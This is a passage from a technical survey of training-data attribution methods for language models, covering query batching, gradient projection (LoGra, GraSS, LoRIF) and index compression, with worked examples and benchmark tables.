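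A test by Sindlinger and colleagues is less reassuring about query batching, though harder to interpret. They used a GPT-2-type model trained on 5.6 billion tokens and pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Each training sentence's score was its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. They compared rank-32 query batching with two methods that compress gradients by random projection, scoring 500,000 training sentences on 16 such pairs for each of four grammatical phenomena. The two projection methods produced similar rankings, with Spearman correlations of 0.90 to 0.97. The correlations between query batching and the projection methods were much lower, at 0.20 to 0.75.

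None of the three methods used uncompressed gradients on both sides, so the test cannot show which ranking was most accurate. The projection methods might agree partly because they compress gradients in similar ways. Subtracting two nearly equal scores also magnifies small errors. If a training sentence has influences of 10.0 and 9.8 on the two sentences, an error of 1 per cent in each score could change the difference from 0.2 to almost 0 or almost 0.4.

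For plain influence scores, a program can avoid this by subtracting the two query gradients before compressing them, because the difference between two log-probabilities has its own gradient. The SVD then uses all 32 terms for the difference, and the pair takes up half the memory.

The disagreement was smaller for the highest scores. Sindlinger and colleagues counted how many of the top ten sentences for each pair contained the grammatical phenomenon in question. Query batching was never the best method, but it was always within 6 percentage points of the best. Its Pearson correlations with the other methods were 0.55 to 0.85, higher than its Spearman correlations, and Pearson correlation gives extreme scores more weight. Query batching therefore probably affects someone who reads only the top documents less than the rank correlations suggest.

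### Eighty questions and five million documents

Ruis and colleagues used query batching to study factual and reasoning questions with two models from Cohere's Command R series, which have 7 and 35 billion parameters. They drew the 5 million documents by going through the pretraining data in its original order and picking six at random from each training batch. Each document has 512 tokens, for a total of about 2.5 billion tokens. They drew 100,000 documents in the same way to estimate the curvature.

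The training gradients came from the base models, while the answers and query gradients came from versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, which answer questions much better. The scores therefore describe how pretraining data influenced a fine-tuned model's answers but leave out the fine-tuning data. As in Grosse and colleagues' work, the scores cover only the parameters in the feed-forward layers, which keeps both the query and training gradients smaller.

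Ruis and colleagues could make only one pass over the documents, and they report that memory limited them to about 80 questions. Grosse and colleagues report that hundreds of compressed query gradients fit easily in memory. The number that fits depends on the rank of the compressed gradients, the size of the model and the hardware, so neither figure is a general limit.

Only a few questions could be included, so the choice mattered. Ruis and colleagues tested each type of reasoning problem on a set of 100 questions and kept the types that a model solved at least 80 per cent of the time. They chose the 40 factual questions so that the model answered half of them correctly. Each model also had 20 control questions, which resembled the others but required no reasoning or recall. In one, the model has to give the slope of a line after the prompt has already stated it.

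Because all the questions shared the same pass, every document had a score for every question. Ruis and colleagues could therefore correlate any two questions' scores across all 5 million documents, and found that documents tend to have similar influence on reasoning questions of the same type. The control questions mostly showed no such pattern, so similar wording alone does not explain it. A word-overlap filter would have made this comparison much harder, because it selects a different set of candidate documents for each question.

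When they read the top documents, Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the length of the document's gradient, which filters out some of the noise. A recompute design discards each gradient during the pass, so the program must first record the gradient's length and any other property that researchers may want later.

### Late queries and large sets of queries

The main limit of query batching is that a late query needs a new pass over the data. People who read influence results often have a follow-up question, such as whether a slightly different prompt would turn up the same documents. For a sample like that of Ruis and colleagues, answering it means computing 5 million gradients again. A gradient index avoids this by storing the training gradients. Low-rank factors can help there too, as Li and colleagues use them to shrink the stored gradients.

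If a set of queries is too large for its compressed gradients to fit in memory together, the program has to split the queries into groups and make a separate pass over the data for each group. At 80 queries per pass, the 5,415 factual queries that Chang and colleagues ran through their index would take 68 passes. Sindlinger and colleagues, who had up to 1,000 sentence pairs per grammatical phenomenon, left query batching out of their larger comparison because the resources it needs grow with the number of queries.

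A researcher may only want to know which documents affected a whole set of answers, such as a model's answers on a benchmark. *Gradient Collection*, a page in the Bergson library's documentation, describes how to add or average the query gradients into a single gradient for this purpose. The influence score is linear in the query gradient, so scoring a document against the summed gradient gives the sum of its separate scores. Scoring each training example then takes no more memory or computation for a thousand queries than for one.

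Combining the questions' gradients hides differences between the questions. A document that helps with half of them and hurts the other half can end up with a score near zero. The combined gradient may also compress badly, because its rank can grow with the total number of tokens in all the questions. With 1,000 questions of 50 tokens each, the upper bound on the rank is 50,000. The matrix in the earlier example can have a rank of at most 8,192, so the bound no longer guarantees any compression. But there is only one combined gradient to store, so a program with enough memory for a second copy of the model can keep it uncompressed.

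## Capturing and projecting training gradients during the backward pass

Faster methods for building a gradient index never form the full training gradients. They work on the two much smaller sets of vectors from which the backward pass builds each gradient. The more obvious method, computing each full gradient and then shrinking it, produces 16 GB of numbers per example for an 8-billion-parameter model and discards nearly all of them.

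### What the backward pass already computes

In a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a weight matrix with $N_o$ rows and $N_i$ columns, the gradient of one training example is a sum over its $T$ tokens, just as it is for a query:

$$G=\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t\,a_t^{\top}.$$

As before, $a_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$ and $s_t$ is the gradient at its output. An ordinary training step sums weight gradients over the whole batch, but these vectors stay separate for each example, so a program that copies them can compute each example's gradient from a single backward pass.

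A hook is a function that a framework such as PyTorch runs each time data passes through a chosen layer. In dattri-LLM, a library by Liu and colleagues, a forward hook records each layer's inputs and a backward hook records the gradients at its outputs. This requires no changes to the training code.

Many training programs save memory with gradient checkpointing, which discards some intermediate results of the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass, so a naive hook would record the same inputs twice. dattri-LLM detects the recomputation and pairs it with the right backward pass. If a layer runs several times in one step, the library treats each run as a separate layer.

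Some other layers fit the same formula. In an embedding table, for instance, $a_t$ is a one-hot vector that marks the token. Normalisation layers have only about one weight per feature, so forming their gradients directly takes less memory than keeping the two factors.

Capturing the factors also makes part of the backward pass unnecessary. At each linear layer, the backward pass computes one product that carries the gradient to the layer below and another that gives the batch's combined weight gradient. Attribution on a finished model never uses the combined gradient, so dattri-LLM has a mode that skips it. On the open model Pythia-410M, Liu and colleagues found that ordinary capture took 7 to 19 per cent longer than capture in this mode.

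### Two factors or one matrix

The factors for one example contain $T(N_i+N_o)$ numbers and the full matrix contains $N_iN_o$, so the factors take less room when

$$T<\frac{N_iN_o}{N_i+N_o}.$$

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, storing a sequence's gradient as factors takes less space than storing it as a matrix if the sequence is shorter than 2,048 tokens. At 512 tokens, the factors contain 4.2 million numbers and the matrix contains 16.8 million. The threshold is higher for wider layers. It is about 6,550 tokens for a layer with 32,768 inputs and 8,192 outputs.

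A program can also compute the dot product of two gradients from their factors. If the second example has factors $s'_u$ and $a'_u$, then

$$\langle G,G'\rangle=\sum_{t}\sum_{u}(a_t\cdot a'_u)(s_t\cdot s'_u).$$

Suppose the first example has two tokens, one with $a=(1,0)$ and $s=(2,1)$ and the other with $a=(0,1)$ and $s=(1,0)$. The second example has one token, with $a'=(1,3)$ and $s'=(1,1)$. The formula gives 1 × 3 for the first token and 3 × 1 for the second, for a total of 6. The full matrix $G$ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 0), and $G'$ has rows (1, 3) and (1, 3). Multiplying matching entries and adding gives 2 + 3 + 1 + 0, which is also 6.

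This formula compares every token of one example with every token of the other, so the number of multiplications grows with the square of the sequence length. Forming the matrices takes $TN_iN_o$ multiplications per example, but each comparison after that takes only $N_iN_o$, however long the sequences are. Forming them saves computation when each gradient is used in many comparisons. The table gives these counts for the 4,096 × 4,096 layer.

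| Comparison | Tokens per example | Multiplications using factors | Multiplications using full matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 query with 1 training example | 512 | 2.1 billion | 17 billion |
| 1 query with 1 training example | 2,048 | 34 billion | 69 billion |
| 100 queries with 100 training examples | 512 | 21 trillion | 1.9 trillion |

The more efficient form can differ between layers of the same model. dattri-LLM estimates the efficiency of both forms for each layer and operation, then uses the more efficient one. The two forms are algebraically equal, so the choice doesn't change the scores beyond rounding error.

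Liu and colleagues tested this on Pythia-410M with one query, batches of eight, and sequences of 32 to 2,048 tokens. The automatic choice was at most about 2.8 per cent slower than the better of the two fixed choices. Always forming the matrices took 16 to 50 per cent longer at lengths up to 512 tokens, and always using the factors took about 17 per cent longer at 2,048 tokens. At 32 tokens, always forming the matrices also needed 4.8 times as much peak memory.

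An index that stores gradients as factors is still too large to be practical. If an 8-billion-parameter model consisted entirely of 4,096 × 4,096 layers, the factors for one 512-token sequence would take 4 GB in half precision, compared with 16 GB for the full gradient, and a million sequences would take 4 petabytes. An index needs a reduction of a thousandfold or more, which most systems get from random projection.

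### Random projection

Random projection replaces a long vector with $k$ random summaries of it. To get one summary, give every entry a random sign and add up the results. If $r$ is the list of signs, and $x$ and $y$ are two gradients, the product of their summaries is

$$(r\cdot x)(r\cdot y)=x\cdot y+\sum_{i\neq j}r_ir_j\,x_iy_j.$$

Each term in the last sum is as likely to be positive as negative, so the sum is zero on average and the product is a noisy estimate of the dot product. Averaging over $k$ independent lists of signs reduces the typical error to about $1/\sqrt{k}$ times the product of the two vectors' lengths. With $k$ = 4,096, that is 1.6 per cent, whether the vectors have a million entries or a billion. By a related result, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a $k$ proportional to the logarithm of the number of vectors is enough to keep all the distances between them nearly unchanged.

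The lemma covers distances and plain dot products. An influence score is more complicated, as Hu, Melkonian and colleagues (2025) note in *GraSS*, because it has an inverse curvature matrix between the two gradients. If the curvature matrix mixes directions the projection keeps with directions it drops, the projected calculation leaves out that mixing. The support for projecting gradients before computing influence is therefore largely experimental.

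The simplest version of the method stores the random signs in a dense matrix with $k$ rows and one column per parameter. For 8 billion parameters at four bytes per entry, each row takes 32 GB, and 4,096 rows take about 128 TB. TRAK (Park et al., 2023), which uses random projections of this kind, avoids storing the matrix by using a custom GPU routine, but it still has to form each example's full gradient, which takes 32 GB for a model of this size. When Choe and colleagues tried TRAK on models with more than a billion parameters, it ran out of memory on 80 GB GPUs.

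Dense projection is also slow, though not prohibitively so. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, computing a gradient for a 512-token sequence takes about 3,072 operations per parameter. Projecting it to 4,096 numbers per layer takes about 8,192, a little under three times as many. In slides on their method, Hu and colleagues put the overhead much higher, at about 4,096 extra epochs of training, but they count only one operation per parameter for computing a gradient.

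Fast transforms related to the Fourier transform remove most of this arithmetic and don't require a stored matrix. They still start from the full gradient, so they don't solve the memory problem.

### LoGra's two-sided projection

LoGra, the method of Choe and colleagues, replaces the one enormous matrix with two small ones per layer. The first, $P_i$, has $k_i$ rows and shortens the layer's inputs. The second, $P_o$, has $k_o$ rows and shortens the gradients at its outputs. Multiplying the weight gradient by one matrix on each side gives

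$$P_o\,G\,P_i^{\top}=P_o\left(\sum_t s_ta_t^{\top}\right)P_i^{\top}=\sum_t(P_os_t)(P_ia_t)^{\top}.$$

The left side projects the full gradient down to $k_o\times k_i$ numbers, and the right side computes the same numbers from the shortened vectors without forming the full gradient.

In the two-token example above, both routes give the same projected gradient. Let $P_o=(1,-1)$ and $P_i=(1,1)$, so each vector shrinks to one number. For the first token, $s=(2,1)$ and $a=(1,0)$ both become 1. For the second, $s=(1,0)$ and $a=(0,1)$ also both become 1. The projected gradient is therefore 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. Starting instead from the full matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 0), subtracting the second row from the first gives (1, 1), and adding those entries gives 2.

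The savings come from using small projection matrices. With $k_i=k_o=64$, a 4,096 × 4,096 layer keeps 4,096 numbers per example. Its two projection matrices have 64 × 4,096 entries each, about 524,000 in total, while a dense projection to the same size would need 69 billion. About 480 such layers make up 8 billion parameters, and their projection matrices have roughly 250 million entries. At four bytes each, these entries take up about 1 GB, compared with 128 TB for the dense version.

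The amount of arithmetic also falls. For a 512-token sequence, shortening the vectors in this layer takes about 270 million multiplications, compared with about 26 billion for the layer's forward and backward passes. In theory, the projection therefore adds about 1 per cent to the layer's computation.

The drawback of two-sided projection is that it is less random than a dense projection with the same output size. Suppose two tokens have identical inputs to a layer but unrelated output gradients. The true dot product of their weight gradients is zero, but only the randomness in $P_o$, which has 64 rows, can cancel the error. The typical error is then about $1/\sqrt{64}$, or 12.5 per cent of the product of the gradients' lengths, compared with 1.6 per cent for a dense projection to 4,096 numbers. If the inputs are also unrelated, the errors from the two sides multiply to about 1.6 per cent.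 Two-sided projection should therefore be noisiest in layers whose inputs are similar across tokens.

### Add-on layers with a zero bottleneck

Choe and colleagues found a way to get the projected gradient from standard software, with no special gradient code. They attach a small side branch to each linear layer, so that its output becomes

$$y_t=Wa_t+P_o^{\top}B\,P_i\,a_t.$$

The matrix $P_i$ shortens the input, a small bottleneck matrix $B$ with $k_o$ rows and $k_i$ columns multiplies the result, and $P_o^{\top}$ expands the product to full size. Every entry of $B$ is zero, so the branch doesn't change the model's output.

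The gradient with respect to $B$ is not zero, however. The input to $B$ is $P_ia_t$. In the backward pass, the gradient $s_t$ passes through $P_o^{\top}$ and reaches the output of $B$ as $P_os_t$. As with any linear layer, the gradient with respect to $B$ is the sum over tokens of the output gradient times the input, which is LoGra's projected gradient. The program only has to compute this gradient for each example, a matrix of 4,096 entries in the example above.

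The branch is structured much like LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a fine-tuning method that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Unlike LoRA, the branch has a separate bottleneck matrix, and nothing in it is trained.

All the gradients in an index and every later query must be projected with the same $P_i$ and $P_o$, because using different random matrices for a query would produce meaningless scores. dattri-LLM generates each layer's matrices from a fixed seed, so that separate runs and devices produce the same ones.

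Projection also changes which form of the gradient is more compact. With both sides shortened to 64, the sequence length above which the matrix takes less space than its factors falls from 2,048 tokens to 32. Nearly all training sequences are longer than that, so Liu and colleagues recommend storing projected gradients as matrices and keeping the factors only for unprojected ones.

### Random or principal directions

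Choe and colleagues also tried filling $P_i$ and $P_o$ with principal directions, found by principal component analysis (PCA), instead of random entries. For $P_i$, they used the directions in which the layer's inputs are largest on average, and for $P_o$, the directions in which its output gradients are largest. These come from the same two summary matrices per layer that EK-FAC uses, and together they approximate the directions in which the loss curves most.

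The reason for keeping high-curvature directions comes from damping. Choe and colleagues write the influence score as a sum over the principal directions of the curvature matrix:

$$\text{score}=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda}\,c_i\,c'_i.$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the curvature along direction $i$, $\lambda$ is the damping term, and $c_i$ and $c'_i$ are the two gradients' components along that direction, each divided by $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$. Under their assumptions, the squares of these components average about 1, so the fraction determines how much a direction typically contributes. With damping of 0.5, the fraction is 0.95 for a curvature of 10 and 0.17 for a curvature of 0.1. Damping already reduces the contribution of low-curvature directions, and projecting onto the high-curvature ones removes it entirely.

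The flat direction dominated the score in the toy model at the start of the report because the gradients there were equally large in both directions. Choe and colleagues, however, estimate curvature from the average squared gradient, so gradients are usually small in a flat direction. They also consider only one direction at a time. A large model has a huge number of flat directions, and their small contributions could still add up to a meaningful amount.

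Choe and colleagues compared PCA with random matrices for projecting each layer's gradient to 128 × 128 numbers, using models small enough to retrain many times. They measured LDS, and they also removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained to see how much the output changed. PCA beat random matrices on the two image benchmarks, a small network trained on pictures of clothing and a larger one trained on CIFAR-10. It did relatively poorly on the only language benchmark, GPT-2 with WikiText.

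They attribute the result to their method for computing the principal directions, which was designed for simple networks that use each weight once per example. A transformer applies the same weights to every token, so the method may have missed the directions of highest curvature. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by repeating the experiment with a better method. They used random matrices for their larger language models.

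Across the three benchmarks, LoGra was slightly less accurate than uncompressed EK-FAC and clearly more accurate than plain gradient dot products and a method that compares the model's internal representations. It also beat TRAK on the image benchmarks, but the language comparison omits TRAK because it had no public version for language modelling. Choe and colleagues say LoGra is accurate because it can use a larger projection dimension than TRAK and because its projected gradients are short enough to compute their curvature matrix directly, without EK-FAC's factored approximation.

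### GraSS: discard first, then project

LoGra still multiplies every input and every output gradient by a small dense matrix. Hu and colleagues replaced these multiplications with two operations that take less compute.

One option is a sparse random projection, which gives each entry of the gradient a random sign and adds it to just one of the $k$ outputs, chosen at random in advance, whereas in a dense projection every entry contributes to all $k$. The sparse version's work therefore doesn't depend on $k$, and it can skip entries that equal zero. Hu and colleagues point out that the gradients of single examples often contain many zeros, because the popular ReLU activation function turns negative values into zero. Many recent language models use smoother functions that rarely give an exact zero, so skipping zeros probably saves less work for them.

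The other operation is a mask, which keeps a random subset of the gradient's entries. It is extremely fast because the program never reads the other entries, but it loses more information.

GraSS applies the mask first and the sparse projection second. For example, if the gradient is (3, 0, −1, 2, 5, 0, 1, 4) and the mask keeps the first, third, fourth and seventh entries, the masked gradient is (3, −1, 2, 1). The sparse projection then computes 3 − 2 = 1 for the first output and −(−1) + 1 = 2 for the second, so the compressed gradient is (1, 2). The amount of work depends only on how many entries the mask keeps.

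For linear layers, this procedure has the same flaw as TRAK, since the program has to form a gradient before masking it. Simply using sparse projections for LoGra's two small matrices does not work well either, because when there are only 64 outputs, many GPU threads need to add to the same one at once and have to wait for each other.

A factored variant, FactGraSS, avoids both problems in three steps:

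1. Mask the inputs $a_t$ and the output gradients $s_t$, keeping for instance 128 random entries of each.
2. Multiply the masked vectors and sum over tokens, which gives a 128 × 128 piece of the weight gradient.
3. Apply one sparse projection to the 16,384 entries of that piece, reducing them to 4,096.

For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, FactGraSS uses only one in every 1,024 gradient entries. Computing those entries for a 512-token sequence takes about 8 million multiplications, compared with 270 million for LoGra.

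Hu and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 with WikiText, retraining on 50 random halves of the data to measure LDS. The table gives the LDS for three projection dimensions per layer and the time needed to compress the gradients at the largest dimension.

| Method | LDS at 256 | LDS at 1,024 | LDS at 4,096 | Seconds at 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 0.119 | 0.182 | 0.234 | 22.2 |
| Two-sided sparse projection | 0.124 | 0.190 | 0.239 | 136.5 |
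| Two-sided random mask | 0.103 | 0.148 | 0.239 | 5.6 |
| FactGraSS with a random mask | 0.113 | 0.178 | 0.236 | 6.3 |
| FactGraSS with a learned mask | 0.110 | 0.186 | 0.238 | 6.3 |

FactGraSS compresses gradients about 3.5 times as fast as LoGra with nearly the same accuracy. The projection dimension affects accuracy far more than the choice of method does. Raising it from 256 to 4,096 numbers per layer roughly doubles the LDS of every method in the table. The learned mask is optimised beforehand to keep the entries that best preserve the dot products between gradients, but it brings no consistent gain here.

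Surprisingly, the random mask works as well as any of the projections at 4,096 numbers per layer, even though it simply discards almost the entire gradient. Hu and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for this.

The result does not hold for every model. On a 13-million-parameter model that generates piano music, with the compression methods combined with TRAK and 8,192 numbers kept for the whole model, a random mask alone had an LDS of 0.15, compared with 0.34 for GraSS and 0.40 for a fast transform applied to the full gradient. GraSS was less accurate than the fast transform but 100 times faster, taking 2.7 seconds instead of 270.

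On a large model, faster compression makes much less difference to the total time. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one GPU, FactGraSS compressed gradients to 4,096 numbers per layer at about 74,000 tokens per second, compared with about 27,000 for LoGra. But computing, compressing and saving the gradients together was only 18 per cent faster with FactGraSS, at about 8,700 tokens per second compared with 7,400.

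These speeds imply that compression took about 27 per cent of LoGra's time, far more than the 1 per cent suggested by counting multiplications. Most of the gap is probably because GPUs are inefficient at multiplying by very thin matrices and spend much of the time moving data. With FactGraSS, the share falls to about 12 per cent. Even a method that compressed gradients instantly would be only about 13 per cent faster overall than FactGraSS, because the forward and backward passes take most of the remaining time.

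### Keeping a random subset of entries

Zhang and Amiri (2025), in *Toward Efficient Influence Function*, compress gradients with only a random mask. They call this dropout, after the training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. In their GPT-2 experiment, compressing all the gradients took 9.8 seconds with the mask and 454 seconds with a fast transform. They do not report a time for LoGra.

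The differences in their retraining tests on larger models are too small to show much about accuracy. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on 2,000 texts, removed the texts that each method ranked as most influential, and fine-tuned it again. A better method should cause a larger rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts new text. Removing 40 per cent of the texts raised perplexity from 25.23 to 26.80 with dropout and 26.79 with LoGra, but removing texts at random raised it to 26.49. When they removed 10 per cent, dropout did no better than random removal.

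Zhang and Amiri also derive a worst-case error bound that is lower for dropout than for dense random projection, though they say the bound may be loose. In a test that used influence scores to find mislabelled examples, dropout was less stable than dense projection when each kept only two numbers per gradient, but about as stable when each kept 8 or 16. The test used a small classifier fine-tuned with LoRA, so it doesn't show how many numbers per gradient a full language model needs.

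Their method computes the full gradient before masking it, which they list as a limitation. The full gradient isn't needed for linear layers, because the entry in row $m$ and column $n$ of the weight gradient is $\sum_t s_{t,m}\,a_{t,n}$. Liu and colleagues therefore compute only the entries they want, directly from the two factors.

Unlike the output of a random projection, each number that a mask keeps still belongs to a known parameter. This matters for methods that account for the optimiser. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each parameter's update according to that parameter's past gradients. A program can apply the same rescaling to the entries a mask keeps, but not to random sums that mix thousands of parameters.

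Liu and colleagues used masks in this way with an attribution method that follows the AdamW optimiser through training. They tested the scores by removing one sequence at a time, repeating the training run and measuring the change in loss on other text. Averaging the scores from ten masks of 512 entries per layer gave a rank correlation of 0.68 with the measured changes on GPT-2 and 0.44 on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. With 8,192 entries per mask, the correlations rose to 0.76 and 0.63. Using every entry raised the correlation on GPT-2 to 0.85 but took 19 minutes instead of 28 seconds. On OLMo 3, using every entry ran out of GPU memory.

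## Shrinking the stored gradients

A projected gradient is far smaller than a full one, but an accurate index is still much larger than the text it covers. Li and colleagues measured this with LoGra on the smallest GPT-2 and the 232,585 training sequences of WikiText-103, roughly half a gigabyte of text. An index of 35.9 GiB had an LDS of 0.137. Quadrupling the projection dimension raised the LDS to 0.214 and the size to 143.7 GiB. Quadrupling it again raised the LDS to 0.312 and the size to 574.9 GiB, about a thousand times the size of the text. EK-FAC without gradient compression had a higher LDS still, 0.394.

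Two recent systems get more accuracy per stored byte. LoRIF, by Li and colleagues, keeps the random projection but stores each projected matrix as a few pairs of vectors. EOGP, by Heo and colleagues, replaces the random directions with carefully chosen ones and stores one bit for each.

### Storing low-rank factors

LoGra shrinks a layer's gradient to a matrix with $d_2$ rows and $d_1$ columns and stores all $d_1d_2$ numbers. LoRIF approximates that matrix by a sum of $c$ rank-1 terms,

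$$\tilde G_i\approx\sum_{k=1}^{c}u_kv_k^{\top},$$

and stores only the vectors, which contain $c(d_1+d_2)$ numbers. A 64 × 64 matrix has 4,096 entries, while its rank-1 factors have 128, a 32-fold reduction.

A program can find the factors by power iteration, which multiplies a starting vector by the matrix and its transpose in turn. Take the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and start from (1, 0). The successive products are (2, 1), (5, 4) and (14, 13), which approach the direction (1, 1). The best rank-1 approximation along that direction has 1.5 in every entry. Its squared entries add up to 9, and the original matrix's add up to 10, so it captures 90 per cent of the matrix's squared size. Li and colleagues used 8 iterations for rank 1 and 16 for higher ranks, and found that more iterations did not help.

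As with the per-token factors, a program can compute dot products directly from the stored vectors, without rebuilding the matrices.

Grosse and colleagues compressed query gradients in a similar way but kept 32 terms per matrix, which was feasible because memory only had to hold the gradients of the current queries. An index holds one gradient for each of hundreds of thousands or millions of training examples, so LoRIF usually keeps a single term. A single term loses much more of a real gradient than of the small matrix above. In a sample of 1,000 gradients per model, it captured 30 to 39 per cent of the squared size on GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. On the 70-billion-parameter Apertus, it captured 55 per cent in the feed-forward layers and 74 per cent in the attention layers. Li and colleagues do not attribute the difference to size alone, because the models also differ in architecture,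 training data and projection dimension.

### Why dimension is the better purchase

Such a crude approximation is worthwhile because it leaves room for a much larger projection. For example, 512 numbers per layer can hold four terms of a 64 × 64 matrix, or one term of a 256 × 256 matrix, which has 16 times as many entries. Doubling both sides of the matrix quadruples the projection dimension but only doubles the storage, whereas quadrupling the rank quadruples the storage. Li and colleagues found that quadrupling the dimension also improved the LDS more than quadrupling the rank did.

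The likely reason is that two-sided projection adds noise. For two gradients with similar inputs, enlarging the projection from 64 × 64 to 256 × 256 reduces the typical error from about 12.5 to about 6 per cent of the product of their lengths. Extra terms reproduce the projected matrix more faithfully, but they cannot remove the noise from projection.

In their GPT-2 experiments, Li and colleagues divided every layer's input and output widths by 4. At that setting, an index of complete projected matrices took 2,298 GiB and had an LDS of 0.353. Keeping one term per matrix cut the index to 16.6 GiB but lowered the LDS to 0.207, a loss of about two-fifths. LoGra, using smaller but complete matrices, needed 143.7 GiB to reach about the same LDS as the one-term index.

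FactGraSS speeds up the projection but, like LoGra, still stores every projected number. In the same GPT-2 test, Li and colleagues gave it 16.6 GiB, and it had an LDS of only 0.097. Adding a learned mask from FactGraSS to LoRIF at 16.6 GiB made projection and factorisation 1.39 times as fast with almost no change in LDS, but at 4.1 GiB the mask lowered the LDS from 0.139 to 0.114.

Li and colleagues recommend choosing the largest feasible projection dimension first when building an index, then adding more terms only if the scores are still not good enough. Very large dimensions make the curvature matrix too big to store, so LoRIF approximates that matrix too.

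### LoRIF on models from 124 million to 70 billion parameters

The GPT-2 test used 487 validation sequences as queries. To measure LDS, Li and colleagues drew 100 random halves of the training data and trained five models on each. The table's width divisor is the number by which they divided each layer's input and output widths. The times cover loading the index and scoring all 487 queries.

| Method | Width divisor | Terms kept | LDS | Index size | Query time |
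|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 8 | all | 0.312 | 574.9 GiB | 211 s |
| LoRIF | 4 | 32 | 0.343 | 511.0 GiB | 287 s |
| LoGra | 16 | all | 0.214 | 143.7 GiB | 56 s |
| LoRIF | 4 | 1 | 0.207 | 16.6 GiB | 26 s |
| LoGra | 32 | all | 0.137 | 35.9 GiB | 16 s |
| LoRIF | 16 | 1 | 0.139 | 4.1 GiB | 3 s |

The 95 per cent intervals are about ±0.01, so the two methods score about the same in the lower two pairs, where LoRIF's index is about a ninth the size of LoGra's. In the top pair, LoRIF is more accurate and its index is slightly smaller, but it is slower. TrackStar, with indexes the same sizes as LoGra's, scored 0.262, 0.180 and 0.134.

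Retraining the larger models was infeasible, so Li and colleagues used tail-patch scores. They indexed fine-tuning data rather than pretraining data, with 2.2 million examples cut to 1,024 tokens each for OLMo-3-7B and 3.8 million cut to 512 tokens each for Apertus-70B. The queries were each model's own answers to 1,000 questions from another dataset.

| Model and method | Width divisor | Terms kept | Tail-patch score | Index size | Query time |
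|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, LoGra | 128 | all | 0.546% | 1,638.6 GiB | 782 s |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF | 128 | 1 | 0.495% | 80.9 GiB | 36 s |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF | 16 | 1 | 0.986% | 647.4 GiB | 470 s |
| Apertus-70B, LoGra | 512 | all | 0.177% | 1,815.1 GiB | 1,088 s |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF | 256 | 1 | 0.262% | 333.7 GiB | 223 s |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF | 64 | 1 | 0.391% | 1,334.7 GiB | 844 s |

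On OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF came within 10 per cent of LoGra's score with a twentieth of the storage. With the larger projection, it scored 1.8 times as high as LoGra with 40 per cent of the storage. LoGra could probably have scored higher with more storage, but halving its width divisor would have quadrupled each index to at least 7 TB, about the capacity of the server's main drive.

These tail-patch scores cannot be compared with those of Chang and colleagues, who trained on one retrieved example at a time. Li and colleagues trained on the top 8 examples for OLMo-3-7B and the top 48 for Apertus-70B, in a single step for each model, and tuned the learning rate by hand. The two models' scores cannot be compared with each other either.

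LoRIF had a smaller lead over LoGra in a more direct test. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 1,024 sequences, then retrained it 50 times, leaving out a different sequence each time. They repeated this with 50 random seeds, for 2,550 training runs in total. LoRIF's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.397 with the measured effects of removing the sequences, against 0.365 for LoGra. This version of LoRIF kept 32 terms per matrix, so the result may not apply to the rank-1 version they ran on the large models.

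A language model also rated the relevance of each query's top-ranked training example from 1 to 5. On OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF averaged 3.04 and LoGra 2.49. On Apertus-70B, they averaged 2.91 and 2.24, and the top example was completely irrelevant for 16 per cent of queries with LoRIF and 41 per cent with LoGra. Influential examples need not look relevant, as the comparison of TrackStar with BM25 showed, but someone reading the results would probably find LoRIF's more useful.

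Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used rank-1 storage in *Follow the Gradient* to filter fine-tuning data for safety. They searched for examples that look harmless but have gradients resembling those of unsafe responses. They projected each layer's gradient to a 32 × 32 matrix and stored a rank-1 approximation, which takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024. They also left out the curvature matrix and ran the backward pass through only the last four transformer blocks. With these shortcuts, eight H100 GPUs processed 939,343 examples in about an hour. Removing the fifth of the data that most resembled unsafe responses cut the success rate of an automated jailbreaking attack by up to 22 per cent.

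Unlike Li and colleagues, they found that the projection dimension had little effect on quality. But their test was narrower. They measured whether the similarity between a maths question and its nearest training example predicts that the model will learn to solve it, and they used plain gradient similarity. A large projection may matter more when a curvature matrix reweights thousands of directions, because the matrix can only reweight directions that the projection keeps distinct.

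### What to keep when the queries are unknown

Random projection treats all directions alike, although some contribute far more to influence scores than others. Because the future queries are unknown, Heo and colleagues treated the choice of directions as a worst-case problem. Write $q$ for the query gradient, $g_i$ for the gradient of training example $i$, and $C=G+\lambda I$ for the curvature matrix. A linear compression method stores the $k$ numbers $V^{\top}g_i$ and later estimates the score as $q^{\top}MV^{\top}g_i$, for some pair of matrices $V$ and $M$ with $k$ columns each. Heo and colleagues look for the pair that minimises

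$$\mathcal{E}(V,M)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{q^{\top}C^{-1}q\,\le\,1}\Big(q^{\top}\big(C^{-1}-MV^{\top}\big)g_i\Big)^2.$$

The expression in the large brackets is the true score minus the estimate. The maximum is the largest squared error that any allowed query produces for a given training example, and the sum averages these maxima over the training set. The size of $q$ must be limited because doubling a query gradient doubles the error. The quantity $q^{\top}C^{-1}q$ is the influence score of a training example whose gradient equals the query's, so the limit is on the same scale as the scores.

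Half-whitening multiplies a gradient by $C^{-1/2}$, which divides its component along each principal direction by the square root of the damped curvature there. If $\tilde q=C^{-1/2}q$ and $t_i=C^{-1/2}g_i$, the influence score is the dot product $\tilde q\cdot t_i$. Heo and colleagues prove that the best $k$ numbers to store are the components of $t_i$ along the top $k$ principal components of the half-whitened training gradients, computed without subtracting their mean.

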